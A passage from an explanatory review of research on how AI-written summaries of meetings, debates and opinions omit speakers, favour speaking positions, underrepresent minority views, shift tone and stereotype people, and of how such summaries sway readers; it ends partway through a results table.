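Some researchers have measured how much AI summaries omit by asking annotators to mark the mistakes in them. Others have compared speakers or sides by coverage, the share of each one's distinct points that appears in the summary. Only the second method can reveal omission bias, which is a systematic difference in coverage between speakers or sides.

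### Omission and invention

Human annotators have found that meeting summaries leave things out much more often than they make things up. In *What's under the hood* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024), four graduate students checked five models' summaries of 35 meetings. These were staged business meetings, real academic meetings and parliamentary committee sessions. Of the 35 summaries by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, 34 omitted crucial information or gave too little detail about an important point. Five contained something invented or misrepresented, and three had a problem with who said or did what.

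Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024), in *What's Wrong?*, had annotators label 200 summaries of meetings from the same collection. Of these summaries, 81% left out a relevant topic or key point altogether, about 62% contained invented or misrepresented material, and 19% referred to a person or thing incorrectly, a category that includes misattribution. These percentages describe the dataset and may not match any product's error rates, because the team deliberately mixed weak and strong models and added 31 error-free summaries as controls.

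Length explains much of the omission. The meetings in that dataset average about 9,070 words and the summaries average 117, or one word for every 78 spoken. Human-written summaries of the same meetings average 109 words, so they must leave out nearly everything too.

Newer models that write longer summaries omit much less. Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, describe how a team at Cisco, which makes the Webex meeting software, tests models for its summaries. The team compared three OpenAI models on 114 meetings: 34 city council meetings, 58 White House press briefings and 22 internal company meetings. For each meeting, AI models drew up a reference list of points and decisions, with about 26 items on average. Two AI judges then checked which items each summary covered and which of the summary's statements the list supported.

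GPT-4.1-mini missed an average of 5.3 points per meeting, and GPT-5.1 missed 1.2. GPT-5.1 also wrote more, so it made more statements that the judges marked as inaccurate (18 per summary, against 12). The share was similar for both models, at a little over 40%. Most of these statements were absent from the reference list. In one summary of a press briefing, the judges marked about 31 of 48 statements as unsupported and none as contradicting the list. Many of the unsupported statements may have been true details that were too minor for the list.

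The team later tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, on the council and company meetings. In the 22 company meetings, it covered 92% of the points, and the judges accepted about 75% of its statements. GPT-5.1 had covered 96% of the points in the same meetings, and the judges had accepted 70% of its statements. GPT-5.4 is the most recent model in any of the studies described here, though vendors have since released newer ones.

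These figures are compatible with the older ones. The graduate students asked whether a summary had missed anything crucial, and a summary that covers 25 of 26 points still misses something crucial if the remaining point is Marek's objection. The Cisco test also uses a loose standard for coverage. If a summary reports that a project was extended but omits the deadline, the point counts as covered, and the summary loses marks only on a separate measure of detail. A judge might even decide that "They also discussed delivery times" covers what Marek said.

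Another weakness of the test is that the same two models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, drafted the reference lists and acted as the judges. If both tend to overlook a certain kind of remark, it will be missing from the lists and won't be counted as an omission. People reviewed the lists for all 22 company meetings, which makes those results more trustworthy. But Zhong and colleagues don't break the results down by speaker, so they can't show whose points went missing.

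### Ten ways to get a conversation wrong

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) defines ten types of error, which help to separate a missing speaker from a missing detail. Five concern the conversation as a whole, and five concern what somebody said within a turn. The examples below apply these definitions to the supplier meeting.

| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn sequence | Turns appear in the wrong order | Marek objects after Priya has announced the decision |
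| Missed turn | The summary does not mention a turn at all | Marek's objection is absent |
| Speaker misattribution | The summary mixes up the speakers | Tom complains about late deliveries |
| Speaker identity bias | The summary assumes someone's gender, race or other identity | Priya becomes "he" |
| Viewpoint distortion | A speaker's claim appears as a fact | "Tarn is unreliable" |
| Wrong linking | Details that belong to different things are joined | The present supplier is 12% cheaper |
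| Changed meaning | A word or phrase alters what the speaker meant | Tarn was late "every morning" |
| Extrinsic conversation | A speaker says something that nobody said | Tom promises to talk to Tarn about punctuality |
| Extrinsic context | The summary adds an outside explanation | Late deliveries are common in the trade |
| Missed conversation | Any detail is missing | Marek objects, but without the four mornings |

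Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, summarized 192 conversations, and annotators checked the summaries against the list. About 30% missed at least one turn, and 73% missed some detail, though Ramnath and colleagues call the second measure extremely harsh. About 21% presented a speaker's claim as a fact, and 70% contained at least one error that the team classes as hallucination, such as swapped turns or invented remarks. The missed turns came mostly from the middle of the conversation. Invented material appeared mostly at the end of the summary, often as a closing comment.

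All the conversations were written chats between one person and an AI assistant, so the percentages are weak evidence about meetings. With only two participants, called "Human" and "Assistant", a summarizer has little chance to confuse speakers or to guess anyone's gender (no summary made that error). But the error categories apply well to meetings, and perhaps the warning about automatic checking does too. The team measured how well other models could find the errors, using a score on which guessing gets 50%. GPT-5 scored 83% on missed turns and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60%. On changed meaning they scored 55% and 52%, barely better than guessing.

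### Rebuilding each speaker from the summary

Counting errors doesn't show whether summaries represent some speakers worse than others. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) devised a way to measure this and applied it to the European Parliament. Their method is based on the idea that if a summary represents a speaker well, someone who has read only the summary should be able to work out what that speaker said.

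They use a debate about office spending to show why older measures fail. John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul thinks that would be a waste, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. They scored four summaries of this debate with two standard measures. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that a summary shares with the original. BERTScore uses a language model to compare word meanings. The last column gives the researchers' own measure, which applies BERTScore to each speaker separately and takes the average.

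| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole text | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Both standard measures rank the fair paraphrase last, below a summary that omits Ringo and one that wrongly reports that John opposes doughnuts. A vendor who chose a model by these scores could end up with one that copies speakers' wording but leaves some speakers out. The speaker-by-speaker measure ranks the paraphrase above both faulty summaries, though only by 0.05 or 0.06. A speaker who cannot be found in the summary scores zero, so if Ringo is omitted and the other two keep their 0.77, the average falls to two-thirds of that, or 0.51.

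To apply the measure to real debates, Cunningham and colleagues gave each summary to Qwen3, a model that had not written any of them. Without seeing the debate, Qwen3 extracted what the summary contained about each speaker's issues, position, arguments and proposals. The researchers then used BERTScore to compare this reconstruction with the original speech. Because the result depends on Qwen3's reconstructions being accurate, they also checked its work. Four models reconstructed 147 speeches, and the correlation between any two models' scores was at least 0.74. Three experts also examined the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate.

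The sample contains 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts. The debates include 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from seven party groups. Five models summarized each debate: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Each model used four methods on both the original multilingual transcript and the English translation, producing 2,000 summaries in total.

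### Speaking order, language and party

When the models summarized a whole debate in one step, the speaker's place in the debate made a large difference. The researchers modelled a speaker's score as a curve. If *x* is the speaker's place, from 0 for the start of the debate to 1 for the last speaker, then

logit(score) = *a* + *bx* + *cx*²

where the logit of a score *s* is the natural logarithm of *s*/(1 − *s*). The squared term allows the score to fall in the middle and rise again. For Claude Sonnet 4, the estimates are *a* = −0.174, *b* = −4.410 and *c* = 3.311. For a speaker halfway through the debate, the formula gives −1.55, which corresponds to a score of 0.17. For a speaker at the very start it gives 0.46. The next table applies the same calculation to all five models. Its last three columns are for a two-level method that the researchers designed as a remedy.

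| Model | One step: start | Middle | End | Two-level: start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The two Claude models favoured early speakers, and the two small models favoured late ones. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 left out many of the people in the middle entirely. GPT-5 treated speakers much more evenly. Its scores showed a modest but statistically significant decline for later speakers and no significant dip in the middle. The choice of model mattered even more than the speaking order, as a speaker in the middle of a debate did better with GPT-5 than the opening speaker did with Haiku 4.5.

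Language had a smaller effect. The researchers used the number of Wikipedia articles in a language as a stand-in for the amount of training text, and speakers of languages with fewer articles tended to get lower scores. The researchers had expected this gap to disappear when the models worked from the English translation, but it remained. They suggest that the Parliament's translators may have lost something by going through a third language. The measure itself may also be a cause, which makes the language result the least secure of the three. It compares an English reconstruction with a speech in, say, Estonian, using software that is less reliable for small languages.

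The Claude models' summaries also conveyed more of what left-of-centre groups said than of what other groups said. Phi-4 showed the same tilt, but only after the two-level method had stopped it from skipping most of the middle of the debate. The researchers split the score into recall, which measures how much of the original speech survives in the reconstruction, and precision, which measures how much of the reconstruction the speech supports. Left-of-centre groups scored higher on recall, so the models tended to leave out more of what other groups had said. This is a different error from attributing to those groups things they hadn't said.

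The analysis accounts for speaking order but not for how long or how concrete each speech was. If left-of-centre members made more specific proposals in these debates, a summarizer with no political leaning could have produced the same gap. The result is a good reason to test summaries for political bias, but it is weak evidence about what caused the gap.

### Instructions and separate summaries

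Cunningham and colleagues told the models to "give equal attention to all speakers in your summary", but this had no significant effect on the bias by speaking order in any of the five models. For GPT-5, scores were also lower when the instruction was included. The estimates imply 0.28 for a speaker in the middle, compared with 0.42 without it. Perhaps the model mentioned everyone so briefly that it left out most of what they said.

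Breaking the task into steps worked better. The two-level method has three stages:

1. The model summarizes each speech alone, under fixed headings for the issue, position, argument and proposal, with a few quotations.
2. It combines all the positions into one summary, all the issues into another, and does the same for the arguments and the proposals.
3. It writes the final summary from these four texts.

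As the table shows, this flattened the curve for all five models, partly because the opening speakers' scores fell with GPT-5 and both Claude models. For Sonnet 4, the middle rose from 0.17 to 0.26 while the start fell from 0.46 to 0.38. Skipping the second stage was not enough for the small models. With Phi-4, it gave the last speaker a predicted score of 0.55 and left the middle at 0.08, a far worse imbalance than before. The method did not generally remove the differences between languages, and a gap between parties remained.

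In *MoDS*, Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025) modelled another remedy on a panel discussion. Their system summarizes collections of documents that disagree about a question, such as whether law school is worth the money. A model plans the topics. For each topic, a moderator model chooses the relevant documents and writes a question tailored to each. Each question goes to a separate "speaker" model, which answers from that document alone, giving whatever it contains in favour of yes and of no. A model then writes the summary from an outline of the answers.

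The team tested this with a 2023 version of GPT-4 on two sets of questions, with about ten documents per question. On the set drawn from a debating website, three-topic summaries cited 87% of the documents. Summaries made by putting everything into one prompt cited 59%, even though the prompt told the model to use as many documents as possible. This is further evidence that an instruction alone has little effect. The difference was larger within each paragraph, at 61% against 28%. On a scale of one to five, 76 people rated the paragraphs as better balanced (3.8 against 2.8) and the text as about equally readable.

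The separate speakers seem to matter most. When the researchers replaced them with one prompt containing all the sources, coverage in the outline fell from 78% to 46%. But citations are only a rough measure of coverage, because a summary can cite a document for a trivial remark.

Neither team tested its remedy on meetings. A notetaker could summarize each participant's remarks separately before combining them, so that a summary of Marek's remarks would go into the final step. But remarks in a meeting depend on one another more than speeches or documents do. Elena's "He's right about that" can't be understood without what Marek had just said, and the transcript attributes her remark to him. The method also costs more because it needs more calls to the model, and only the vendor can reorganize the steps.

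### Minority views among thousands of opinions

Parliamentary debates have named speakers and a few dozen speeches. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) instead examined how a model summarizes hundreds of short written opinions from the public. The researchers built a dataset, DeliberationBank, with 3,000 opinions from people in the United States. It covers ten questions on subjects such as tipping, health insurance and tariffs, and 300 people answered each one.

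Another 4,500 people then judged summaries. Each wrote their own opinion and rated from one to five how well a summary represented it. They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was, indicated whether they would approve of policymakers using it, and compared it with another summary.

The researchers used 3,600 of these sets of judgements to train a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. Its scores on the remaining 900 had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model tested. DeliberationJudge took 0.03 seconds per rating, while most of the other models took more than eight seconds.

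A correlation of 0.48 is still modest. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because each rating came from one person and people differ. Averages over many opinions should be more reliable than any single score. But when the researchers compared the judge's ranking of five summarizing models with people's rankings, agreement was weakest on how well the summaries represented people's opinions (a rank correlation of 0.60), although five models are too few for much confidence in that number.

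The team used this judge to compare 18 models and found little difference between them. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5-mini had the highest average score, 0.62, and a very small version of Qwen3 had the lowest, 0.55. Scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions. One asked whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative effect, and the other was the open question "How has AI changed your life?" They identified minorities in two ways. First, they counted people who said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Second, they looked for opinions with unusual content, using software to convert each text into numbers that represent its meaning and pick out the tenth of the texts furthest from their neighbours. On tariffs, they did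 this separately among supporters, opponents and the undecided, so someone who held a common position for an uncommon reason could still be counted in the minority.

| Group | Tariffs | How AI has changed your life |
|---|---|---|
| People who considered their own view a minority one | up to 0.08 lower | about 0.02 lower |
| Opinions with unusual content | about 0.03 lower | about 0.04 lower |

All 18 models represented both kinds of minority less well on average, with few exceptions for unusual opinions. The minorities' small size does not explain this gap, because it was only 0.001 to 0.002 when the researchers drew groups of the same size at random. They repeated the test for unusual opinions on all ten original questions and found an average gap of 0.036.

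Of the people who either felt they were in the minority or gave an unusual answer, fewer than one in ten did both. One person who felt in the minority on tariffs had written that it was too early to tell, as many others had. Another had used AI to help brew kombucha, which was unusual, but did not feel part of any minority. A vendor that tested its summaries for fairness to only one of these groups could easily miss unfairness to the other.

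### How large these gaps are

The scores in DeliberationBank can be converted back into the ratings people gave. The researchers mapped an eight-point range, from −1 to 7, onto a scale from 0 to 1, because the comparisons between summaries needed a wider range than the ratings. A gap of 0.08 therefore equals 0.64 points on the original five-point scale. The gaps for unusual opinions equal about a quarter to a third of a point, and the gap of 0.02 equals 0.16 points. Most of these differences are small enough that one reader might not notice them, but the largest is about as big as the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

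An average can also hide differences between individual opinions. A gap of a third of a point could mean that summaries represented every unusual opinion slightly less well, or that they represented most of them well and left a few out. The difference matters for decisions because a single missing fact can mislead the reader.

Another problem is that the gaps come from DeliberationJudge's predictions rather than from ratings by the people concerned. If the model tends to give unusual texts low scores because it saw few of them in training, its scores would show a gap even where the summary was fair. The random groups can't rule this out, because their texts are ordinary. A real gap also isn't always a fault, since any short summary of 1,000 opinions will represent a common view better than a rare one, such as an opinion about the benefits of AI for making kombucha.

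The effects of speaking order in the parliamentary debates were larger. With Claude Sonnet 4, a speaker in the middle of a debate scored well under half as much as the opening speaker. That is a large drop, although the two studies use different scales, so their numbers aren't comparable.

### Why only one study found an effect of order

The DeliberationBank researchers also tested whether an opinion's place in the list affected how well summaries represented it. They gave two models the first 500 and then all 1,000 opinions on each of the two questions, and found no pattern in the scores across positions.

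The main reason for the disagreement is probably repetition. If a model ignores opinion number 500 in DeliberationBank, that opinion can still count as represented, because a similar one near the top of the list may already have put the same view into the summary. In the Parliament, a speaker gets credit only for what the summary attributes to that speaker by name. A member whose argument appears under a colleague's name gets no credit for it, though DeliberationBank would count the view as represented.

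The studies also tested different models. DeliberationBank looked for order effects in GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B, neither of which summarized the parliamentary debates. Among the models that did, GPT-5, a close relative of GPT-5-mini, showed the weakest effect.

Unlike the order of a list of survey answers, the order of speeches in a parliamentary debate is meaningful. Debates in the European Parliament usually open with those presenting a report and those speaking for the party groups, and a good human summary might well give them more space. Cunningham and colleagues did not shuffle the speeches, so part of the early speakers' advantage may reflect what they said. But what early speakers said can't easily explain why Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the end of the same debates, which points to a weakness in how models handle long texts.

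### From the parliament to the office

It matters who said what in office meetings, as it does in the parliamentary debates. Marek runs the kitchen, so his objection about late vegetables carries more weight with his name attached. The speaker-by-speaker measure is therefore more relevant to meetings, and the effect of speaking order deserves attention.

The omissions might even fall on objections in particular. A discussion often begins with a proposal and ends with a decision, so the objections come in between. Marek spoke after Tom had made his case and before Priya closed the matter. A model that tends to omit the middle of a transcript would keep the proposal and the decision but lose the reasons against, as happened in the catering company's email. This is an inference from studies of parliamentary debates and of the chats in DIAL-SUMMER, where missed turns also came mostly from the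 middle. None of these studies tested it in a workplace.

There are reasons to expect a smaller effect in short meetings. A twenty-minute meeting produces a much shorter transcript than a parliamentary debate with 25 prepared speeches. People in meetings speak several times, so a point that a model misses in the middle may come up again near the end. The weaker effect in GPT-5 also suggests that better models may reduce the problem. But customers often don't know which model writes their summaries, and vendors have a reason to use cheaper ones. Zhong and colleagues describe the smaller GPT-5-mini as a credible default where cost matters.

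The findings on party and language are harder to apply to workplace meetings, because most office disputes don't divide along political lines and most meetings take place in one language. A team that switches between languages may need to check its summaries more carefully. In meetings held in English, speech recognition makes more errors with some accents than with others, which is probably a greater concern than anything the summarizing model does afterwards.

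The results on minority opinions apply most directly to staff surveys and large consultations, where a model condenses hundreds of comments. A lone dissenter in a meeting of four is hard to overlook, because they make up a quarter of the participants. Marek's view could still be underrepresented for the same reason the unusual opinions were, if he is the only person to mention reliability and the rest of the discussion is about price.

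These studies show that models treat some speakers and views worse than others. None of the studies compared AI summaries with minutes or notes by people at the same meetings, so they don't show whether a colleague taking notes would have treated those speakers and views any better.

### What fair coverage could mean

The studies also apply different ideas of fairness. Suppose ten employees discuss the Tarn contract, eight in favour and two against, and the summary has 200 words for their arguments. Giving the two sides equal space means 100 words each, while giving each person equal space means 160 words for the supporters and 40 for the opponents. If space depends on the evidence, the opponents could get most of it, because they have delivery records and the supporters are mainly repeating a price.

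Cunningham and colleagues judge models by whether their summaries represent every speaker with the same accuracy, whatever the speaker's party, language or place in the debate. Under this standard, if most speakers are on one side, that side will take up most of the summary. The minority gap in DeliberationBank applies a similar standard to opinions. Balepur and colleagues separately measure whether a summary is "fair", meaning it draws equally on sources for yes and for no, and whether it is "faithful", meaning it reflects the split among the sources provided.

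They measure both with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. If *p* is the share of the cited sources on each side and *q* is the share that the standard requires, the divergence is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the two sides. If the ten employees are the sources, a summary that cites them all scores a perfect 0 for faithfulness, because its 80% to 20% split matches theirs. For fairness it scores 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.19. A summary that draws equally on both sides scores 0 for fairness and 0.22 for faithfulness. No summary can satisfy both standards when sources are split 80% to 20%, so a vendor that calls its product fair should say which standard it means.

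Giving both sides equal space in a summary shows clearly that a decision was contested and keeps a small minority's view from being left out. But a managing director who reads 100 words for a proposal and 100 against might wrongly conclude that the staff were evenly divided. Balepur and colleagues limit their method to questions on which both answers are equally valid, and exclude ones such as whether the earth is flat. The positions people take in a meeting may not be equally valid, so equal space can give one person's poor argument more weight than it deserves.

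Giving each view space in proportion to its support shows accurately how many people held it, but can leave out a small minority altogether. If 2% of the staff hold a view, their share of a 200-word summary is four words. The number of people who raise a point is also a poor guide to its importance when only one member has noticed something the group needs to know. In many meetings, nobody counts how many people hold each view, and some people are hard to classify. Elena liked the price and also agreed with Marek about the deliveries, so it isn't obvious which side she is on.

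Some of this conflict disappears if the summary reports the numbers separately from the reasons. "Eight in favour, two against" takes five words, and the rest of the text can then explain each side's main argument without misrepresenting its support. A shortage of space is often a poor excuse for leaving an objection out. "Marek opposed the contract because Tarn delivered late on four of twenty trial mornings. Priya wants the figures checked before anyone signs" takes 22 words, and a strictly proportional rule would give the opponents 40. The Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for a group to endorse, has a different aim, which is to find wording that people on both sides can accept.

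Giving space according to the evidence best suits a decision record, because a reader mainly needs the facts that could change the decision. It is also the hardest standard to check, since someone has to judge which facts those are. If the model makes that judgment, it takes a position in the discussion instead of only reporting it. Tom might say that late deliveries on four mornings out of twenty are normal for a new supplier, and Marek that no kitchen can work that way. A summarizer that used its own view to decide how much space to give the late deliveries would be settling their disagreement.

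## How a summary's wording shifts its readers

A summary can mention Marek's objection and still mislead the managing director about it by changing the wording. The table below illustrates five such changes, using a few remarks added to the supplier meeting.

| Change | Said at the meeting | Written in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| A conditional yes becomes agreement | Priya: "We go with Tarn, and let's check those delivery figures before anyone signs." | "The team agreed to move to Tarn." |
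| An objection becomes a concern | Marek: "I'm against this. They were late four mornings out of twenty." | "Marek raised a concern about delivery times." |
| A named dissent becomes "some felt" | Marek: "I run the kitchen, and I can't work with a supplier like that." | "Some felt that reliability could be an issue." |
| A suggestion becomes an action item | Elena: "Maybe somebody could ask Tarn for a one-year deal." | "Elena to negotiate a one-year contract." |
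| Doubt disappears | Tom: "I think we'd save about 12%, if our orders stay the same." | "The contract will save 12%." |

"The team agreed" drops Priya's condition and implies that Marek consented, which he didn't. "Concern" is milder than "against", and colleagues can note a concern and carry on, so the managing director can't tell that Marek would have voted no. "Some felt" removes the name that gives the objection its weight and presents a delivery record as a feeling. The action item assigns Elena a job she didn't accept and makes her passing idea look like a group decision. A summary form with a field for each task's owner may encourage this, because the model has to enter a name. Without Tom's "I think" and "if", whoever prepares next year's budget may enter the 12% as a fact.

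People who take minutes make the same changes, sometimes on purpose. "Some felt" can protect a junior employee who criticized the boss's plan, and "concern" can keep the peace between colleagues who still have to work together. None of the research below counted these five changes in meetings. DIAL-SUMMER came closest, and found that about a fifth of chat summaries presented a speaker's claim as a fact. Other researchers have measured changes of tone, which are easier to count.

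### How often summaries change the tone

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 interviews from the US broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The team counted a change of framing when the two labels differed, which happened in 21.86% of summaries on average across the four models and two kinds of text.

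During peer review, Alessa and colleagues added two newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, in the last two rows of this table.

| Model | Interviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 22.1% | 14.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.8% | 16.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 26.2% | 34.5% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 41.9% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 45.9% | 27.8% |

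The published version of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports 26.42%, the average of all twelve rates. The headline figure rose because the newer models did worse, especially on interviews. All six models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so a notetaker that runs on a leading model could do better. But these results give no reason to assume that newer models have solved the problem.

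Alessa and colleagues report the direction of change for the first four models. Complete reversals between positive and negative were rare, occurring in less than 1% of interview summaries and between 1.6% and 4.0% of review summaries. Most changes were to or from neutral. With reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral (6% to 7% of summaries for three of the models and 21% for Phi-3-mini), so the summaries toned down praise. With interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral (9% to 13%), but almost as many summaries changed from neutral to negative (7% to 9%).

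Making a negative passage neutral is similar to calling an objection a "concern". The interviews are also the closer match to meetings because they consist of people talking. But the changes went in both directions, so the study doesn't show a general tendency to soften criticism.

Unlike the Amazon study, Quan's *Soft Deception by Design* found that AI summaries made the sentiment of hotel reviews more positive on average, especially for hotels with low ratings. Perhaps summaries tend to moderate strong opinions, both praise for a good product and complaints about a bad hotel. That would fit both studies, though neither tested it.

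### What a single label can miss

One example in the paper shows how hard it is to reduce a text to one label. A customer calls a tablet fun and useful for the price, and still enjoys it most of the time, but is returning it because it has too little storage. GPT-3.5's summary mentions the customization and the apps in half a sentence, then lists the faults and the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the pair counts as a change of framing. But many readers would call the review negative too, because the customer is returning the tablet.

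A peer reviewer made the same criticism, that forcing one label on a text with good and bad points may oversimplify the change. Some of the 21.86% could therefore come from borderline texts that the labelling model might have put in either category. The measure also misses changes that matter a lot in meetings. "Marek opposed the contract" and "some opposed the contract" would probably get the same label, as would a plan and a firm commitment to it. The rate is evidence that summaries often change a text's tone, but it doesn't estimate how many meeting summaries misrepresent somebody.

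Alessa and colleagues found that instructions helped very little. They told Llama 3 to summarize without bias, keep the sentiment unchanged and avoid framing bias. Its rate of framing bias fell from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews but rose from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews. The most effective method they highlight for reviews made negative words less likely as the model wrote. This lowered the rate to 13.6%, but the share of summaries that leaned on the beginning of the review rose from 7% to 18%.

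Similarly, the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) reports that LLMs editing social media posts on contested topics consistently changed the posts' direction, even when instructed to preserve the original meaning. Preserving meaning should be easier when editing a post than when summarizing a meeting, because the model doesn't have to leave anything out.

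### Wording and the speaker's race and gender

Summaries can also describe some people differently from others. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, studied 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans told the story of their lives, chapter by chapter. These sections averaged about 3,500 words. Three small open models summarized each one five times and listed the person's core values. The researchers measured how far the language of each summary strayed from the speaker's.

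Shared wording was similar for all groups, but similarity of meaning differed. With one model, it was higher for white men than for Black men and women. With another, it was higher for white men than for white women, and with the third, it was lowest for Black men. The researchers also scored the texts for warmth and competence, two dimensions psychologists use to describe stereotypes. All three models increased the warmth of Black men's stories more than that of some other groups' stories. White men's stories gained the most in competence.

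People in different groups may have told different kinds of stories, which weakens these comparisons. A second test addressed this by having the models summarize the same interviews again with one added sentence giving the person's race and gender. With that sentence, all three models listed self-awareness or personal growth less often among the values of Black men. One model listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. Because the interviews were unchanged, these differences come from the models' response to the added sentence.

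Three psychology students who knew the interviews well checked summaries of eight of them. They found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black people's stories, and more gender stereotypes about men than about women. One summary turned a man's account of growing up with few positive experiences of white people into a "hatred for white people". Another stated that a man's whole life had revolved around addiction, although he had also talked about doing well at school early on. The students' ratings did not always agree with the automatic scores. For two of the models, the students rated summaries of white people's stories as warmer on average. The two methods aren't strictly comparable, since the students rated the finished summary and the software measured how it had changed from the transcript.

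Subbiah and colleagues describe many of the differences as small. Life stories are also far more personal than most meetings, so a discussion of vegetable suppliers gives a model fewer chances to stereotype anyone. But a notetaker usually has people's names, which can suggest gender and ethnicity even when nobody adds a sentence to the prompt. It would take a separate test to find out whether names have the same effect. If they do, the competence scale would matter most in a workplace, because a reader who has never met Marek may judge his objection by how capable he sounds.

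### Readers of one-sided summaries

A summary's wording can affect decisions only if it affects what readers think. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with 2,004 US adults. The experiment was preregistered, meaning the researchers published their main hypotheses beforehand. Participants saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food, with four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary, which the researchers had told GPT-4o to write about only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw the same results without a summary.

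Everything in the summaries was already on the page, and people spent about the same time reading whether or not they had a summary. Any difference between the groups therefore probably came from emphasis and repetition rather than new facts.

The next table gives the average shift towards the summary's position, compared with the control group, on scales from one to six. The numbers in brackets are Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two groups by the standard deviation of the answers. Researchers often call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

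| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 (0.25) | 0.40 (0.27) |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 (0.09), not significant | 0.35 (0.21) |
| Support for a related policy | 0.06 (0.04), not significant | 0.34 (0.23) |

Both kinds of summary shifted attitudes, but only the summaries of harms clearly affected intentions and policy support. The difference between the two kinds was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. The effects are also small. A shift of 0.4 points would not turn a firm opponent of raw milk into a supporter, but it could matter in a close decision.

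Summaries of benefits had more effect on the attitudes and intentions of people who knew little about the topic. The managing director similarly knows little about the deliveries, and the email he receives favours Tarn. But real notetakers aren't told to present only one side, so the average meeting summary should be less slanted than these one-sided summaries and have less effect.

Accurate text can still influence its readers. Every sentence of the catering company's email was true, and Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports on research in which AI summaries of history subtly shifted readers' political opinions even though the facts were correct.

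### A much larger effect in a small test

The published version of Alessa and colleagues' research on framing includes a test of how AI summaries of product reviews affect readers. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, the 70 participants said they would buy the product 84% of the time after reading a summary and 52% of the time after reading the original review. Alessa and colleagues report that people were 32% more likely to buy after reading the summary, but the difference is 32 percentage points. In relative terms, participants were about 62% more likely to say they would buy.

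The choice of examples explains much of the effect's size. According to MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*, the researchers looked for cases of extreme reframing, such as a clearly negative review that had become positive. In the main study, such reversals made up only 1.4% to 2.2% of review summaries for the first four models. The two headline numbers therefore don't show that a quarter of summaries change readers' decisions by 32 points. The test shows that a complete reversal can change what people say they would do, but it provides much less evidence about the more common shift from negative to neutral.

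### Reading the summary first

When a company emails its meeting recaps, absent colleagues often read the summary before they learn anything else about the meeting. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a summary first matters, in a preregistered experiment with 278 people. Participants rated each of four products (a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags) three times: after reading the seller's description, after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and after reading whichever of those they hadn't yet seen. The team edited real Amazon summaries by hand so that each product had a positive and a negative version covering the same features.

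On average, the summary moved people's attitude 0.64 points in its own direction on a five-point scale. The effect of order can be worked out from the researchers' statistical model. For someone with an average rating beforehand, the expected shift towards the summary is

shift = 0.387 − 0.232*v* + 0.503*f* − 0.362*vf*

where *v* is 1 for a positive summary and −1 for a negative one, and *f* is 1 if the person read the summary before the reviews and 0 if after. A negative summary that comes first, for example, gives 0.387 + 0.232 + 0.503 + 0.362, or about 1.48 points.

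| | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Read before the reviews | 0.30 | 1.48 |
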